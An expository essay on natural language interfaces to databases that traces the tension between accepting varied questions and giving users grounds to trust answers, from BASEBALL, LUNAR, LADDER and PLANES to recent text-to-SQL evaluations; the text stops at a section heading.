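# The tradeoff between generality and assurance in natural language database interfaces

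## What a database interface translates, and how it can fail

A natural language interface to a database is a program that translates a question in ordinary language into a formal query, runs the query and returns the result. It lets a manager who doesn't know a query language ask which department has no programmers, without waiting for someone who does. Database interfaces were among the first uses of automatic language processing, and one of the earliest, BASEBALL, dates from 1961. For decades, builders wrote the translation rules by hand. Today language models do most of the translating, and the task is usually called text-to-SQL.

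People want both generality and assurance from such a program, but the two conflict. Generality is the range of questions, phrasings and databases that the program accepts. Assurance is the grounds a user has for relying on an answer before acting on it. Users who could work out the answer themselves would have little need for the interface, so these grounds usually have to come from something other than the answer itself.

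### A small university database

*Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990) reviews the field and illustrates it with a database about one university department. The database is relational, which means that it stores all its data in tables, in this case six.

| Table | Columns | What one row records |
|---|---|---|
| PEOPLE | Id, Name, Address | a person |
| STUDENTS | StudentId | that a person is a student |
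| LECTURERS | LecturerId, Salary | that a person is a lecturer, and the salary |
| COURSES | CourseId, CourseName, LecturerId | a course and its one lecturer |
| TAKES | StudentId, CourseId, Grade | a student's registration for a course, and the grade |
| REQUIRES | CourseId, RequiredCourseId | that one course is a prerequisite for another |

This list of tables, columns and links is the schema. A key is a column, or combination of columns, whose value identifies a single row. In PEOPLE the key is Id, and in TAKES it is StudentId and CourseId together, because a student can take many courses and a course can have many students. A foreign key is a column that holds key values from another table, such as LecturerId in COURSES. LecturerId holds only an identifier, so finding the lecturer's name requires matching it against Id in PEOPLE. This matching is called a join. If Algebra's LecturerId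 is 7 and the person with Id 7 is Jones, the join puts Algebra and Jones in the same row.

SQL is the standard formal language for querying relational databases. A query in SQL states which columns to return, which tables to combine and which conditions the rows must meet. For the question "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" Copestake and Sparck Jones give a query that looks like this in present-day notation:

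```sql
SELECT teacher.Name
FROM People AS student
JOIN Takes             ON Takes.StudentId  = student.Id
JOIN Courses           ON Courses.CourseId = Takes.CourseId
JOIN People AS teacher ON teacher.Id       = Courses.LecturerId
WHERE student.Name LIKE '%Smith'
  AND Courses.CourseName IN ('Basic Maths', 'Algebra');
```

The query starts from the people whose names end in Smith. The first join finds their registrations, the second finds the courses, and the third goes back to PEOPLE to find the lecturer. The single verb "teaches" therefore becomes three joins. Copestake and Sparck Jones see this as the main attraction of asking in English. Other tools can let people write queries without knowing SQL syntax, but English can also let them do so without knowing how the tables are laid out.

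Much of what the translation needs is missing from the schema. No column links a lecturer to a student, so someone has to tell the interface that a lecturer teaches a student if the lecturer gives a course the student takes. Nothing marks Basic Maths and Algebra as mathematics courses either. If the department adds a geometry course, the query above will leave it out until someone updates the definition of a mathematics course, and the result won't show that anything is missing. The query also doesn't distinguish between students named Smith, so if two are enrolled, it returns the lecturers of both in one list.

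Other facts are implicit in the schema, but a program cannot use them until someone spells them out. For example, "Which courses does every lecturer teach?" could mean the courses that all lecturers share, or a list of courses for each lecturer. Each course in this department has exactly one lecturer, so a program that has been given this rule can reject the first reading.

Rayner (1993), in *Abductive Equivalential Translation and its application to Natural Language Database Interfacing*, put this dependence into a formula. Let Q be the logical form of the question and D an expression about the contents of the database. Let Γ be a body of background knowledge, such as the definition of "teach", and A a set of assumptions that may turn out to be false. D is then a translation of Q if

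Γ ∪ A ⇒ (Q ≡ D)

The question and the query are equivalent given the background knowledge and the assumptions. If either changes, the same query may answer a different question. The thesis describes CLARE, a system from the research institute SRI that displayed the assumptions it used. In one session, the user asked it to list all payments made during 1990. CLARE could build a query only by assuming that SRI had made all the payments, and it displayed that assumption, so a user who meant another company's payments could see the mismatch.

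### The parts of generality and of assurance

An interface's linguistic coverage is the range of phrasings it can interpret, and its conceptual coverage is the range of subjects it can answer questions about. An interface can be broad in one and narrow in the other. Copestake and Sparck Jones list four ways to ask who teaches the courses with more than eight students, among them "Whose courses have more than eight students?" and "Who lectures on a course that over eight students go to?" A program might accept all four and still fail on "Where does Dr Robinson lecture?" because the database has no information about rooms, in which case rewording the question would not help. Users often cannot tell which limit they have hit. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes people who keep rephrasing questions about salaries to a system that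 has no salary data, and others who give up on questions the system could have answered if they were worded differently.

The query language also limits which questions an interface can translate. "Which courses have to be taken before the course on databases?" is plain English, and REQUIRES holds all the facts needed to answer it. But the answer includes the prerequisites of the prerequisites, to any depth, and the relational query languages of 1990 could not express that in a single query, though later versions of SQL can. Portability, the ease of moving an interface to a new database, is a separate issue. LADDER, a system of the late 1970s, worked with large databases and impressed its contemporaries, but Androutsopoulos and colleagues note that each new application needed a new grammar.

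Assurance also has distinct parts. The most obvious is correct translation, which a user can get without knowing that the translation is correct. Suppose the interface knows only the sense of "take" that applies to students, and someone asks "Who takes the course on databases?" The answer is right if the person meant the students and wrong if they meant the lecturer, but the program behaves identically in both cases.

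An interface is predictable if users can foresee which questions it can handle. MASQUE, an experimental system, could handle a question about the capitals of countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not the same question without the second "bordering". Even if MASQUE translated the first question perfectly, a user who saw it succeed would have had no reason to expect the shorter one to fail.

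The database does not record where Dr Robinson's lectures take place, so no interface to it can answer that question. One program might decline to answer and describe what the database does cover, while another might print Dr Robinson's home address or a list of courses. Only the first program fails visibly, by making it clear that it does not have the answer.

Finally, a user or a colleague may be able to inspect the translation, as with CLARE's printed assumption. Inspection may catch an error but does not prevent one. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the query by choosing only from an approved list of business terms and routes between tables, and ordinary code turns the plan into SQL. The same plan always produces the same query, and a person can read both. Ai adds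 that this does not prove the query is correct, since the model can still choose the wrong item from the list.

### Three outcomes and one score

An interface can respond to a question in three ways. It can return the right answer, visibly decline with an error message, a request to rephrase or a notice that the data are missing, or return a wrong answer that looks right, which is a silent error. A refusal takes some of the user's time, whereas the harm from a silent error depends on what the user does with the answer. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, similarly contrasts a business query that fails to run, which is obvious and does little harm, with a plausible wrong figure that goes on to a dashboard with nothing to mark it as wrong.

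The usual measure for learned systems is execution accuracy, the share of questions whose query returns the same result as a reference query on a test database. It counts refusals and wrong answers alike as failures. Suppose two interfaces each answer 80 questions out of 100 correctly, but the first declines the remaining 20 and the second returns wrong figures for them. Both score 80%, even though one in five of the second interface's answers is wrong and none of the first's are. More generally, let c, r and w be the shares of right answers, refusals and silent errors, so that c + r + w = 1. Accuracy is c, but a user who receives an answer needs to know the chance that it is right, which is c / (c + w). With an accuracy of 80%, that chance can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

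*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in a program that answers questions about Chicago crime records. A filter first rejects requests it classes as irrelevant. It rejected eight of the 96 test questions in every run, which capped accuracy at 91.7%. Another four to six questions per run produced wrong results, mostly because the program interpreted an ambiguous question differently or used different query logic. Their SQL passed validation, so it did not trigger the loop that repairs failed queries. An accuracy score counts rejected questions and wrong results alike, but a user would notice only the rejections. The program can also give a wrong answer after a correct query, because the component that writes the answer in English receives only the first ten rows of the result.

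Ai counted the outcomes separately. On 38 questions about insurance data, each run three times, the system with the approved list produced one refusal and no wrong results in 114 runs. A language model that wrote SQL directly from the schema produced 29 wrong results. In seven more runs, its result matched the right one only because the data happened to make them agree. Execution accuracy on that one database would count those seven as correct, but they could become errors if the data changed. The comparison favours Ai's system because it had business definitions that the direct approach lacked, and because Ai developed it while inspecting the benchmark. Because the comparison is between two whole systems, it cannot show how much of the gap came from restricting the model.

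Some questions have no correct query. Lee built a benchmark of 400 tasks on two artificial company databases, and 184 of the tasks have an accepted answer. On the rest, the system should ask what the user meant, abstain or refuse. "Revenue", for instance, is ambiguous when the company defines two revenue figures. On the 80 test tasks, Lee's system answered 24 of the answerable questions, all correctly, but also answered 13 questions that called for a clarification or an abstention. A test of only answerable questions would have found no silent errors. The system also declined many answerable questions, so an evaluation should separate warranted refusals from needless ones. The numbers are small, Lee built both the system and the benchmark, and Lee found that some test material had leaked into development. Other benchmarks penalise a wrong answer more heavily than an abstention.

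A correct answer can still mislead. Copestake and Sparck Jones imagine a user who asks which lecturers earning more than £20,000 teach the courses on user interfaces, and who gets an empty list. The list could be empty because no lecturer earns that much or because the department has no such courses, and a user who assumes the wrong reason comes away with a false belief.

### Habitability and the dilemma of 1990

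An older term for predictability in this field is habitability. Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, called a language habitable if "users can express themselves without straying over the language's boundaries" into sentences it does not allow. Any practical interface accepts only part of English, and people must be able to stay within that part while they think about their work. Watt saw that this is difficult to achieve, because a subset with every English sentence appropriate to a subject would be "impossibly large". The designer must cut it down a great deal and still keep it habitable.

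*Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers* (Hone and Baber, 2001) describes the two ends of Watt's scale. At the minimum, a system accepts one sentence for each meaning a user might want to express. A fully habitable system accepts every paraphrase of each meaning, which soon requires more combinations than anyone can build. The minimum serves people badly because their word choices differ so much. Hone and Baber cite Furnas and colleagues (1987), who reported a failure rate of 80 to 90% for systems that recognise only one word for each object or action.

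Three years earlier, Watt's *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* had considered why part of English should be harder to keep to than an artificial language. Watt imagined an American archaeologist talking to a French colleague who knows a little English. The American tries a simple sentence, sees that it works, and moves on to similar ones, sooner or later using one the colleague can't follow. A computer user does the same. If the program accepts "Is a neuron here?", the user will soon try "Is there a neuron here?", which feels like the same sentence. Someone writing in a programming language has fewer such habits and knows when an expression is new. Watt thought this explanation highly plausible but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

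Copestake and Sparck Jones presented the problem as a dilemma. One option is to keep the accepted language small, but it is very hard to design a small language that can express enough, avoids ambiguity and still seems natural. Its limits are also not apparent to users. A form shows its limits on the screen, whereas a program that replies to English encourages people to treat it as an intelligent agent, and they then have to find its limits by trial and error. This defeats the purpose for occasional users, who came to the interface because they had no time to learn a query language.

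The other option is to accept much more English. Large grammars and vocabularies are hard to build, and, as Copestake and Sparck Jones put it, "wider coverage increases the problems of ambiguity". Each new sense of a word multiplies the possible readings, so a sentence with three words of two senses each has up to eight readings before the program rules any out. An interface with a small vocabulary can still misread a question. If it has only one meaning for "take", it won't detect any ambiguity in "Who takes the course on databases?", even though the person asking may have meant the other one.

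A program that detects two readings of a question can guess which is meant or ask the user. It might guess from the data. For example, if nearly every student takes several courses, it could infer that "Who takes more than one course?" is probably about lecturers. Copestake and Sparck Jones considered such inferences dangerous, especially since users may well be unable to tell from the result that the program has misread their question. They preferred to have the program restate the question in unambiguous words and run the query only after the user approves the restatement. The user then has to read the restatement carefully, and the designer has to make the program produce clear and unambiguous paraphrases, which is hard.

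In 1990, an interface that could handle almost unrestricted English was far out of reach. Language models have since made one feasible, but the requests it accepts can be ambiguous. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) uses the term "silent choice" for a case where a model picks one interpretation of an ambiguous request without telling the user. The resulting SQL is correct for that interpretation, so a check for faulty SQL finds no error. In one example, replies from two of four models mentioned that the request left a choice, and only one of those replies also gave the alternative interpretation, a ratio of two averages.

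## Grammars written for one database, 1961 to 1979

The first database interfaces could accept fairly ordinary English because each dealt with a single subject. When a database covers only baseball games or only moon rocks, most words in a question have only one plausible meaning, and a designer can write that meaning into the program by hand.

In 1961, Green, Wolf and colleagues, in *Baseball*, described a program that answered questions about one year of American League games. For each game, BASEBALL stored the month, day, place, teams and scores. It turned a question into a specification list, which gave a value for each thing the question mentioned and a question mark for the thing it asked about. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became

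```
Place = ?
Team  = Red Sox
Month = July
Day   = 7
```

The program then looked for games that matched every line and printed their places. Its dictionary gave the word "play" no meaning, and the program could ignore the verb because its data contained only games that teams had played. "Boston" could mean the city or the Red Sox, but with only two candidates, a short routine could choose between them from the context.

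Green and colleagues also restricted the language. A question had to be a single clause without "and", "or" or "not", and without words like "most" and "highest". Users could not ask about sequences, such as whether the Red Sox ever won six games in a row. Green and colleagues thought these limits mattered little, because users could break a complex question into simpler ones.

BASEBALL usually rejected a question it could not handle. It could also misread a question without detecting the error, so it printed the specification list for the user to check. Some questions were ambiguous even in this narrow domain. The designers knew of five meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" They expected the most powerful improvement to be letting the computer ask the user questions.

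### LUNAR and the geologists' questions

*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of the rocks and soil from the Apollo missions. LUNAR's database held a table of 13,000 chemical analyses and a topic index to documents, and its dictionary had about 3,500 words. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database recorded aluminum as AL2O3 and that type of rock as TYPEAS.

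The first component was a parser, which worked out the grammatical structure of the question. Its grammar was an augmented transition network, a set of states connected by arcs. The parser starts in one state and follows arcs until it reaches the end of the sentence. A word arc consumes one word. A push arc consumes a whole phrase, which the parser analyses in another part of the network before returning. A jump arc moves the parser to a new state without consuming any words. In a very simple network, "Which samples contain silicon?" would need a push arc for "which samples", a word arc for "contain" and a second push arc for "silicon". The network is "augmented" because its arcs can also store pieces of the sentence and test them later. If one path fails, the parser backs up and tries another. The output is a tree that shows how the subject, verb and object fit together, and the procedure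 does not depend on geology.

The geology came in with the second component, a set of rules that each paired a pattern in the tree with an action. These rules turned the tree into an expression in a formal language. A request for all samples that contain silicon becomes

```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES)
   : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON)
   ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The part after the slash names the things to go through, the part after the colon gives a condition, and the part after the semicolon is what to do with each thing that meets it. A question with "some" or "more than three" instead of "every" has the same form, with a different quantifier after FOR.

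The third component ran this expression as a program. The subroutine for SAMPLES produced the samples one at a time, and the subroutine for CONTAIN returned true or false for each. Woods called the approach procedural semantics. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explained the meaning of a statement by the conditions under which it is true. Woods wrote those conditions as procedures that a computer could carry out, so in LUNAR the meaning of "contain" was whatever its subroutine checked.

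A query in LUNAR's formal language had an exact meaning, but that meaning could differ from what the geologist had in mind. To answer "Does every sample contain silicon?", LUNAR would check whether the table recorded silicon for each sample. The answer could therefore be no simply because nobody had tested one of the samples for silicon. A program could instead use a general fact, such as that every sample contains some amount of each element, to answer yes without looking at the table. Woods designed the formal language to allow both methods, but LUNAR mainly used the first.

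Woods had wanted a method that would work with any database. To show that his method was general, he applied it to data that nobody had designed for answering questions, the transition network of a parser, so that a user could ask how many arcs left a particular state. But every new subject needed its own subroutines. Moerdler (1987), in *A Survey of Interfaces to Data Base and Expert Systems*, adds that each subject also needed a new set of rules for relating English to the data, because LUNAR's rules could not be reused.

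In 1971, LUNAR's developers demonstrated a preliminary version at a lunar science conference in Houston, where geologists entered 111 requests. LUNAR answered 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, which the developers could easily fix. Without those errors, LUNAR might have answered 90%. The remaining 10% failed because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. Moerdler gives rounder figures of 80% for the correct answers and 10% for the clerical failures.

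The developers excluded from these percentages questions that the database could not answer and questions with comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, quotes their remark that many people asked questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained. The percentages therefore measure linguistic coverage and are weak evidence of conceptual coverage. According to Moerdler, LUNAR did less well with people who were not geologists, because their questions tended to go beyond its data.

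An assistant typed the questions exactly as the geologists asked them, so the test also did not cover the geologists' own spelling and punctuation. One published request reads "K / RB RATIOS", and Tennant asks whether LUNAR would also have accepted "potassium rubidium ratios" or "K-RB ratios". None of the 22 requests that the developers published uses a word like "it" or "those" to refer to an earlier question, possibly because the geologists were not at the keyboard. The 10% of serious failures may include both visible refusals and silent errors. Still, the geologists had no instructions about phrasing, so the demonstration is good evidence that a hand-written grammar could handle most of what specialists asked about a narrow subject. Woods notes that LUNAR was never fully tested in operational use.

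### Ships and ports as parts of speech

LUNAR's grammar described English in general and left the subject matter to a later stage. A semantic grammar builds the subject matter into the grammar itself, using categories such as SHIP or PORT where an ordinary grammar would have "noun" or "noun phrase". In *Semantic grammar*, Burton offered this as an engineering technique for subsets of English in limited subjects, rather than mainly as a theory of language. Such a grammar never produces a reading that makes no sense for the subject, because it allows a port only where a port could appear.

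The best-known example is LADDER, which answered questions about the US Navy's ships. Its developers wrote its grammar with LIFER, a tool for building interfaces between casual users and existing programs (Hendrix, 1977, *Lifer Manual*). LADDER had three layers of software between the user and the databases, which were stored on several computers (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978, *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data*). The first layer translated the English. According to SRI's *A Ladder User's Guide (Revised)*, LADDER then planned a series of queries, chose the computers to run them on, connected to those computers over the Arpanet and recovered from certain errors.

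Moerdler gives a typical LADDER template, which in slightly tidied notation is

```
What is the <ATTRIBUTE> of the <SHIP>
   →  ((NAM EQ <SHIP>) (? <ATTRIBUTE>))
```

Suppose that a user types "What is the length of the Constellation?" and that this is the only template. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It matches "What is the" word for word.
2. It finds "length" in the list of attributes and puts it in the first slot.
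3. It matches "of the" word for word.
4. It finds "Constellation" in the list of ships and puts it in the second slot.
5. It copies both words into the right-hand side, which becomes `((NAM EQ CONSTELLATION) (? LENGTH))`. This is an instruction to find the ship with that name and return its length.

The program doesn't need to identify the subject or interpret "of". But if the user asks "What is the Constellation's length?", the match fails at the fourth word, because the template requires an attribute after "What is the" and the Constellation is a ship. The question is correct English and has the same answer, but someone has to write a second template before the program can accept it.

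"What is the length and the home port of the Constellation?" would fail too, until the designer adds rules that allow several attributes in a row. Those rules would not help with a question about two ships, because SHIP is a separate category and needs its own rules. A general grammar of English can describe "and" once for all noun phrases. Moerdler identifies the need to repeat rules for each category as one reason LADDER's grammar was hard to move to another subject.

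LIFER made some allowance for the way people write. Users could define their own synonyms during a session. If no template matched the input, the program compared it with the structure of the previous question. After the question about the Constellation's length, a user could type only "home port" to ask for the ship's home port.

The full LADDER grammar had many more templates but still had gaps. Tennant gives these examples, most of them from a 1978 evaluation by Miller, Hershman and Kelly. PECOS is a ship.

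| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu | accepted |
| What is distance between PECOS and Honolulu | rejected |
| What is the distance between Honolulu and PECOS | rejected |
| How far is PECOS from here | accepted |
| What is distance from PECOS to here | rejected |

LADDER required "the" before "distance", though not before "PECOS". Tennant does not explain why LADDER rejected the version with Honolulu first, but a template with a slot for a ship followed by a slot for a place would reject it. Although a designer could repair each of these faults quickly, a user had no way to foresee them, which is the problem Watt had called habitability.

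### PLANES

*The PLANES System*, by Waltz, Finin and colleagues, applied a semantic grammar to a larger and messier database, the US Navy's flight and maintenance records for 48 aircraft over two years. The records came in roughly forty formats, each with ten to twenty fields, many of them in code. PLANES was meant to let people with no training get answers from these records, so it had to tolerate misspellings, abbreviations and incomplete sentences.

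PLANES worked in four phases. The first, parsing, put words into a standard form, corrected spelling and matched the request against stored patterns. When one user typed "Jule", PLANES offered June and July as corrections. The patterns relied on smaller networks that each recognised one kind of phrase, such as a time period or a type of aircraft. PLANES saved these phrases in context registers. After asking how many flights plane 3 made in February 1973, the user could type only "March?" and PLANES would take the rest from the registers.

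In the second phase, interpretation, PLANES translated the request into a small program in a query language, using information about which files held which facts and in what codes. The third phase ran the program on the database. The fourth presented the answer as a number, list, table or graph, depending on what the user had asked for or on the shape of the data. For a question about the flight hours of plane 3 in January 1973, PLANES selected that plane's records for the month, added up the field for total hours and printed 33.

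PLANES also printed its interpretation, but in the nested lists and abbreviations of its internal notation. An aircraft officer would have had to know that TOTHRS meant total flight hours and BUSER meant a plane's serial number. The designers admitted that the notation was harder to understand than English and planned to replace it with an English paraphrase.

These grammars relied a good deal on the narrowness of their subjects. Waltz and colleagues could find only two ambiguous words in the subject PLANES covered, "wing" and "flight", and concluded that any interpretation PLANES found was very probably right. But Tennant, who later tested PLANES with users, reports that it took "perform" to refer to maintenance, the word's most frequent meaning in the records. This worked for "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7", but PLANES misinterpreted "How many flights did plane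 3 perform in May". A narrow subject removes many of a word's meanings, but the designer can still pick the wrong one from those that remain.

In May 1976, Waltz and colleagues estimated that PLANES would answer no more than 25% of a novice's questions. They expected rapid improvement and thought a practical system would need to answer about 90% of questions without rephrasing.

### RENDEZVOUS and the origin of confirmation

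LUNAR and LADDER depended on a grammar that covered the user's question. Edgar F. Codd, who invented the relational database, instead assumed that the grammar often would not cover it, and designed a system called RENDEZVOUS to recover when that happened. Koutrika (2024) recounts in *Natural Language Data Interfaces* that Codd wanted casual users to use their own language freely, even if they knew nothing about database systems and little about what a particular database contained. Codd proposed RENDEZVOUS in 1974 and had a working version by 1978.

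According to Moerdler, RENDEZVOUS was designed to allow for incomplete questions, misunderstandings by the program, and users who were wrong about the database. It was meant to accept any relevant question. An analyser translated as much of the question as it could into ALPHA, a formal query language, without requiring a complete grammatical sentence. If part of the question remained unclear, a diagnostic routine started a dialogue, often with a menu of choices. A third component translated the finished ALPHA query back into English. The program ran the query only after the user approved this restatement, a step now usually called confirmation.

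Suppose the university department from the previous section had such a system, and a lecturer typed "marks Smith algebra". The analyser would first reduce the words to standard forms, replacing "marks" with "grade". It would then recognise "algebra" as a course and "Smith" as a person. But PEOPLE holds both students and lecturers, so Smith could be someone who received the grades or someone who taught the course. The program would show both choices in a menu, and the lecturer would pick the first. It would then display a restatement such as "Find the grade of every student named Smith in the course called Algebra". A lecturer who knew that two students had that name could notice the word "every" and add a first name. The program would run the query only after the lecturer approved the restatement.

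Because the program produces the restatement from the formal query, it can reveal a mistranslation that repeating the user's words would hide. Users can catch the error before they see a wrong figure and believe it. BASEBALL's printed list had a similar purpose, but users could ignore it and read the answer. RENDEZVOUS required them to respond, which made the exchange longer for every question, including those the program had interpreted correctly at once.

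Tennant observes that RENDEZVOUS, unlike most systems, appeared in print with sample inputs it could not accept. Tennant thought the purpose was to show off the clarifying dialogues, and that translating English was mainly a way to get to them. The published dialogues therefore show how recovery worked, but give little evidence of how much English the analyser could translate unaided.

### CO-OP and questions with false assumptions

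A restatement does not help if the program has interpreted the question correctly but the user is wrong about the facts. When a search found nothing, BASEBALL printed "NO" for a yes/no question and "NO DATA" for any other, whatever the reason. CO-OP, which Jerrold Kaplan described in 1979, tried to determine why a search had found nothing.

In Moerdler's example, a user asks which students received an F in a certain course last year, when nobody taught the course. CO-OP would respond that the course was not taught last year, instead of giving the correct but misleading answer "None".

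To find such false assumptions, CO-OP represented each question as a graph, in which nouns stood for sets and verbs or prepositions for the links between them. The sets in "Which students received F's in linguistics courses?" are students, F's and linguistics courses. CO-OP first ran the whole query. If it found any students, it listed them and stopped. If it found none, it ran the smaller parts of the graph as separate queries. If the query for "linguistics courses" returned nothing, CO-OP would report that there were no such courses. If the courses existed, it could check whether any F's had been given in them.

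The check required no knowledge of universities, because it only ran parts of the original query. Everything specific to a subject was in CO-OP's dictionary, which listed the database fields that each noun could refer to. This made CO-OP easier to move to a new database than LUNAR, although someone still had to build the dictionary. But the check ran only when the answer was empty, so a user who assumed there was only one student named Smith, and got a list combining the grades of two, received no correction. An empty answer could also mean only that nobody had entered the data.

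### Petrick's complaint

By the mid-1970s, some researchers pointed to successful prototypes and thought it was time to build large practical systems, while others thought nobody yet knew enough to do so. In a 1976 paper that Tennant quotes, Stanley Petrick attributed the disagreement to a lack of evidence. He wrote that LUNAR was the only question-answering system anyone had tried to evaluate against the needs of its intended users. Few researchers had even tried to describe how much English their systems covered.

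Petrick had made a small check of this kind on SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's famous program for conversing about simulated toy blocks. He combined constructions from the published dialogue into new sentences, adding no new words or concepts, and asked Winograd which of them SHRDLU could process. Winograd thought it could handle few of them, and Petrick called the program's coverage "spotty".

Tennant later used PLANES to show why published examples are a poor guide, printing twelve requests and inviting readers to guess which ones PLANES had interpreted correctly. The five it had interpreted correctly came from a paper by Waltz, and the other seven look much the same. PLANES could handle a period between two dates, for instance, but not a list such as "March 2 and 3".

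Most researchers went on publishing only their successes. Of the 42 papers on language processing at the main international conference on artificial intelligence in 1977, Tennant found only four that described any evaluation beyond a few correctly analysed examples. Tennant wrote or co-wrote two papers on evaluation for the next conference, in 1979, but 35 of the other 38 papers on language did not mention it.

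## What happened when people used them, 1978 to 1985

In 1978, Miller, Hershman and Kelly tested LADDER, the interface to the Navy's ship records, on 13 people with search and rescue experience. According to Tennant, several days in advance each participant received a packet explaining the database's files and fields. Each participant then had 90 minutes of training, which included more than 200 sample queries and an expert's comments on 39 queries the participant had written. The test consisted of 15 requests for information, which an expert could have answered with 18 queries. The evaluators lost the data for one participant and excluded two others, who had made little or no progress.

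Tennant objected to the exclusions and to the amount of training. People who had studied 200 acceptable queries were showing how well they could learn LADDER's English, but the interface was meant to accept theirs. The evaluators had considered testing people without training, but LADDER was so strict about grammar and vocabulary that they thought untrained users were bound to do badly. When Tennant tested PLANES, the interface to the Navy's flight and maintenance records, he gave users no such training.

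### Fourteen students and PLANES

The 14 participants were students at the University of Illinois's Aviation Institute, all of them pilots within weeks of qualifying in aircraft maintenance. Tennant gave them a written description of the data but no advice on how to phrase questions. They worked on seven problems in random order. Tennant set each problem as an empty table or graph to avoid suggesting any wording. One graph, which the student had to complete for plane 4, had the months of 1973 along the bottom and "NOR hours" (hours "not operationally ready") up the side. An expert in PLANES could have solved all seven problems with eight questions. The students asked an average of 28, in sessions of an hour and a half to two hours.

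Users typed 429 questions, and Tennant excluded 27 that hit software faults unrelated to language. PLANES handled 68.4% of the remaining 402 properly and 29.1% improperly, and could not interpret the other 2.5%. It therefore got nearly twelve questions wrong for each one it could not interpret. If every wrong interpretation had led to an answer, about 70% of its answers would have been right. PLANES showed users a paraphrase of its query before running it, so they could catch some of the errors, but Tennant's figures do not show how many.

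PLANES treated every input as a database query and skipped words it did not recognise, so it rarely stopped without answering. One student asked whether plane 4 had flown "only three missions" in the last days of June. PLANES ignored "only" and interpreted "three" as a malfunction code. Another question began "What is the time taken for flight", and PLANES replied with the time of day because a routine for simple requests had matched the first few words and dropped the rest. The second mistake is obvious, but the first is harder to detect from the answer alone.

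Even so, few wrong answers ended up in the students' tables and graphs, and these accounted for less than 10% of the points lost. The students lost most of the other points because they ran out of time, or because they had failed to get the data and knew it. They could probably spot wrong answers more easily because the empty tables showed what kind of figure belonged in each cell, and because they knew about aircraft. A manager with an open question would have less to check an answer against. The students ran out of time partly because the computer took 68 seconds on average to respond, so a student who asked 28 questions spent about half an hour waiting.

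The share of questions that PLANES handled properly ranged from 39.1% for one student to 89.4% for another, but it was a poor guide to their progress, and Tennant saw no correlation between it and their scores on the problems. Some students completed the graph for plane 4 by asking about one month at a time, which gave them a dozen easy successes. Others asked for all the months at once, which took a single question if it worked, though one student needed eight attempts. The students who asked for all the months at once had overall success rates about 20% lower. On average, the students solved five of the seven problems. Tennant writes that four of them solved all seven but also, inconsistently, that nobody solved one of the problems.

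The students who went month by month retyped the whole sentence each time. After the first question, PLANES would have accepted just "Feb" and then "Mar", but none of them tried it. They had settled on a narrower language than PLANES allowed. An error count does not show this extra effort, because each of those questions succeeded.

The test problems also favoured PLANES. In an earlier trial, Tennant had asked people who knew about aircraft, but not how PLANES worked, to make up realistic problems. These problems proved too difficult, and some needed information about pilots, which the database did not hold. Tennant therefore chose problems that PLANES covered well for the main test. Like LUNAR's results in Houston, the 68.4% mostly measures linguistic coverage, and PLANES would probably have done worse on the students' own questions.

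### One reply for two kinds of failure

Tennant used a list of requests to show how misleading published examples can be. The list also shows the difficulties users faced. Seven of the requests follow, with the reasons for the failures.

| Request | Result | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73 | correct | |
| How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR | wrong | "hours" and "of NOR" were not next to each other |
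| Give me the hours of NOR that it had in June '73 | wrong | the designers had forgotten to include "hours of NOR" |
| What types of aircraft are there | correct | |
| What planes do you know about | wrong | PLANES had no stored reply for this wording |
| Let my favorite plane mean plane 7 | correct | |
| Now I want to talk about A7's | wrong | PLANES tried to turn it into a database query |

A designer could fix the failure on the third request in minutes. Fixing the second would require a different kind of parser, because PLANES interpreted each phrase separately and could not connect two parts of a phrase that were separated by the rest of the sentence. Users could not tell an oversight from a limit of the method, so they could not work out which other wordings would fail.

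Missing data made this worse. When students in the early trials asked about pilots or maintenance staff, PLANES could not detect that its database lacked this information. Systems of the time typically answered a failed question with a request to rephrase it. Tennant pointed out that this reply is misleading when the data are missing, because it implies that some other wording will work. The user cannot tell that the difficulty is "conceptual rather than linguistic", and learns nothing about what the database contains. Tennant later helped to build a menu system that displayed its own limits.

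Tennant saw users rephrase a question repeatedly, but in the case he reports, PLANES had the data they wanted. In the early trials, people who wanted figures for two consecutive days usually typed a list of dates instead of a period, and PLANES could not handle lists of dates. Unless someone stepped in, they tried many variations before they found one that worked. To the user, this would feel the same as searching for the right way to ask about pilots, which could never succeed. The repeated salary questions that Androutsopoulos and colleagues later described are the clearest evidence that users did keep rephrasing questions that could not be answered.

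Rephrasing also works only if people can think of another phrase. An earlier program of Tennant's answered questions about university courses, and one user always asked which courses "deal with" a topic. The program did not recognize the expression and prompted the user several times for a paraphrase, but the user would not stop using it and so could not use the program at all.

Codd's RENDEZVOUS was the only system Tennant knew of that dealt directly with questions outside its subject. It used a list of warning words. With a database about parts and shipments, the word "managers" triggered a reply that the database held no information on managers. The method is crude, since someone has to guess the words in advance, but it lets the user know that rephrasing will not help.

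In a second test, Tennant removed the parser. Students typed their questions to a researcher, who ran the database queries for them. Their task was to find out why aircraft had spent 25% more hours out of action in 1971 than in the other years on record. Much of what they typed was not a database query. They asked what the output "NIL" meant, asked to see data again and explained what they had meant by an earlier question. After the researcher turned down some requests, they also began to ask what was possible before requesting it, such as whether they could get a summary for a particular year. They could find the limits of the database this way, but no one in the main test asked PLANES a question of that kind.

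### Reports from working offices

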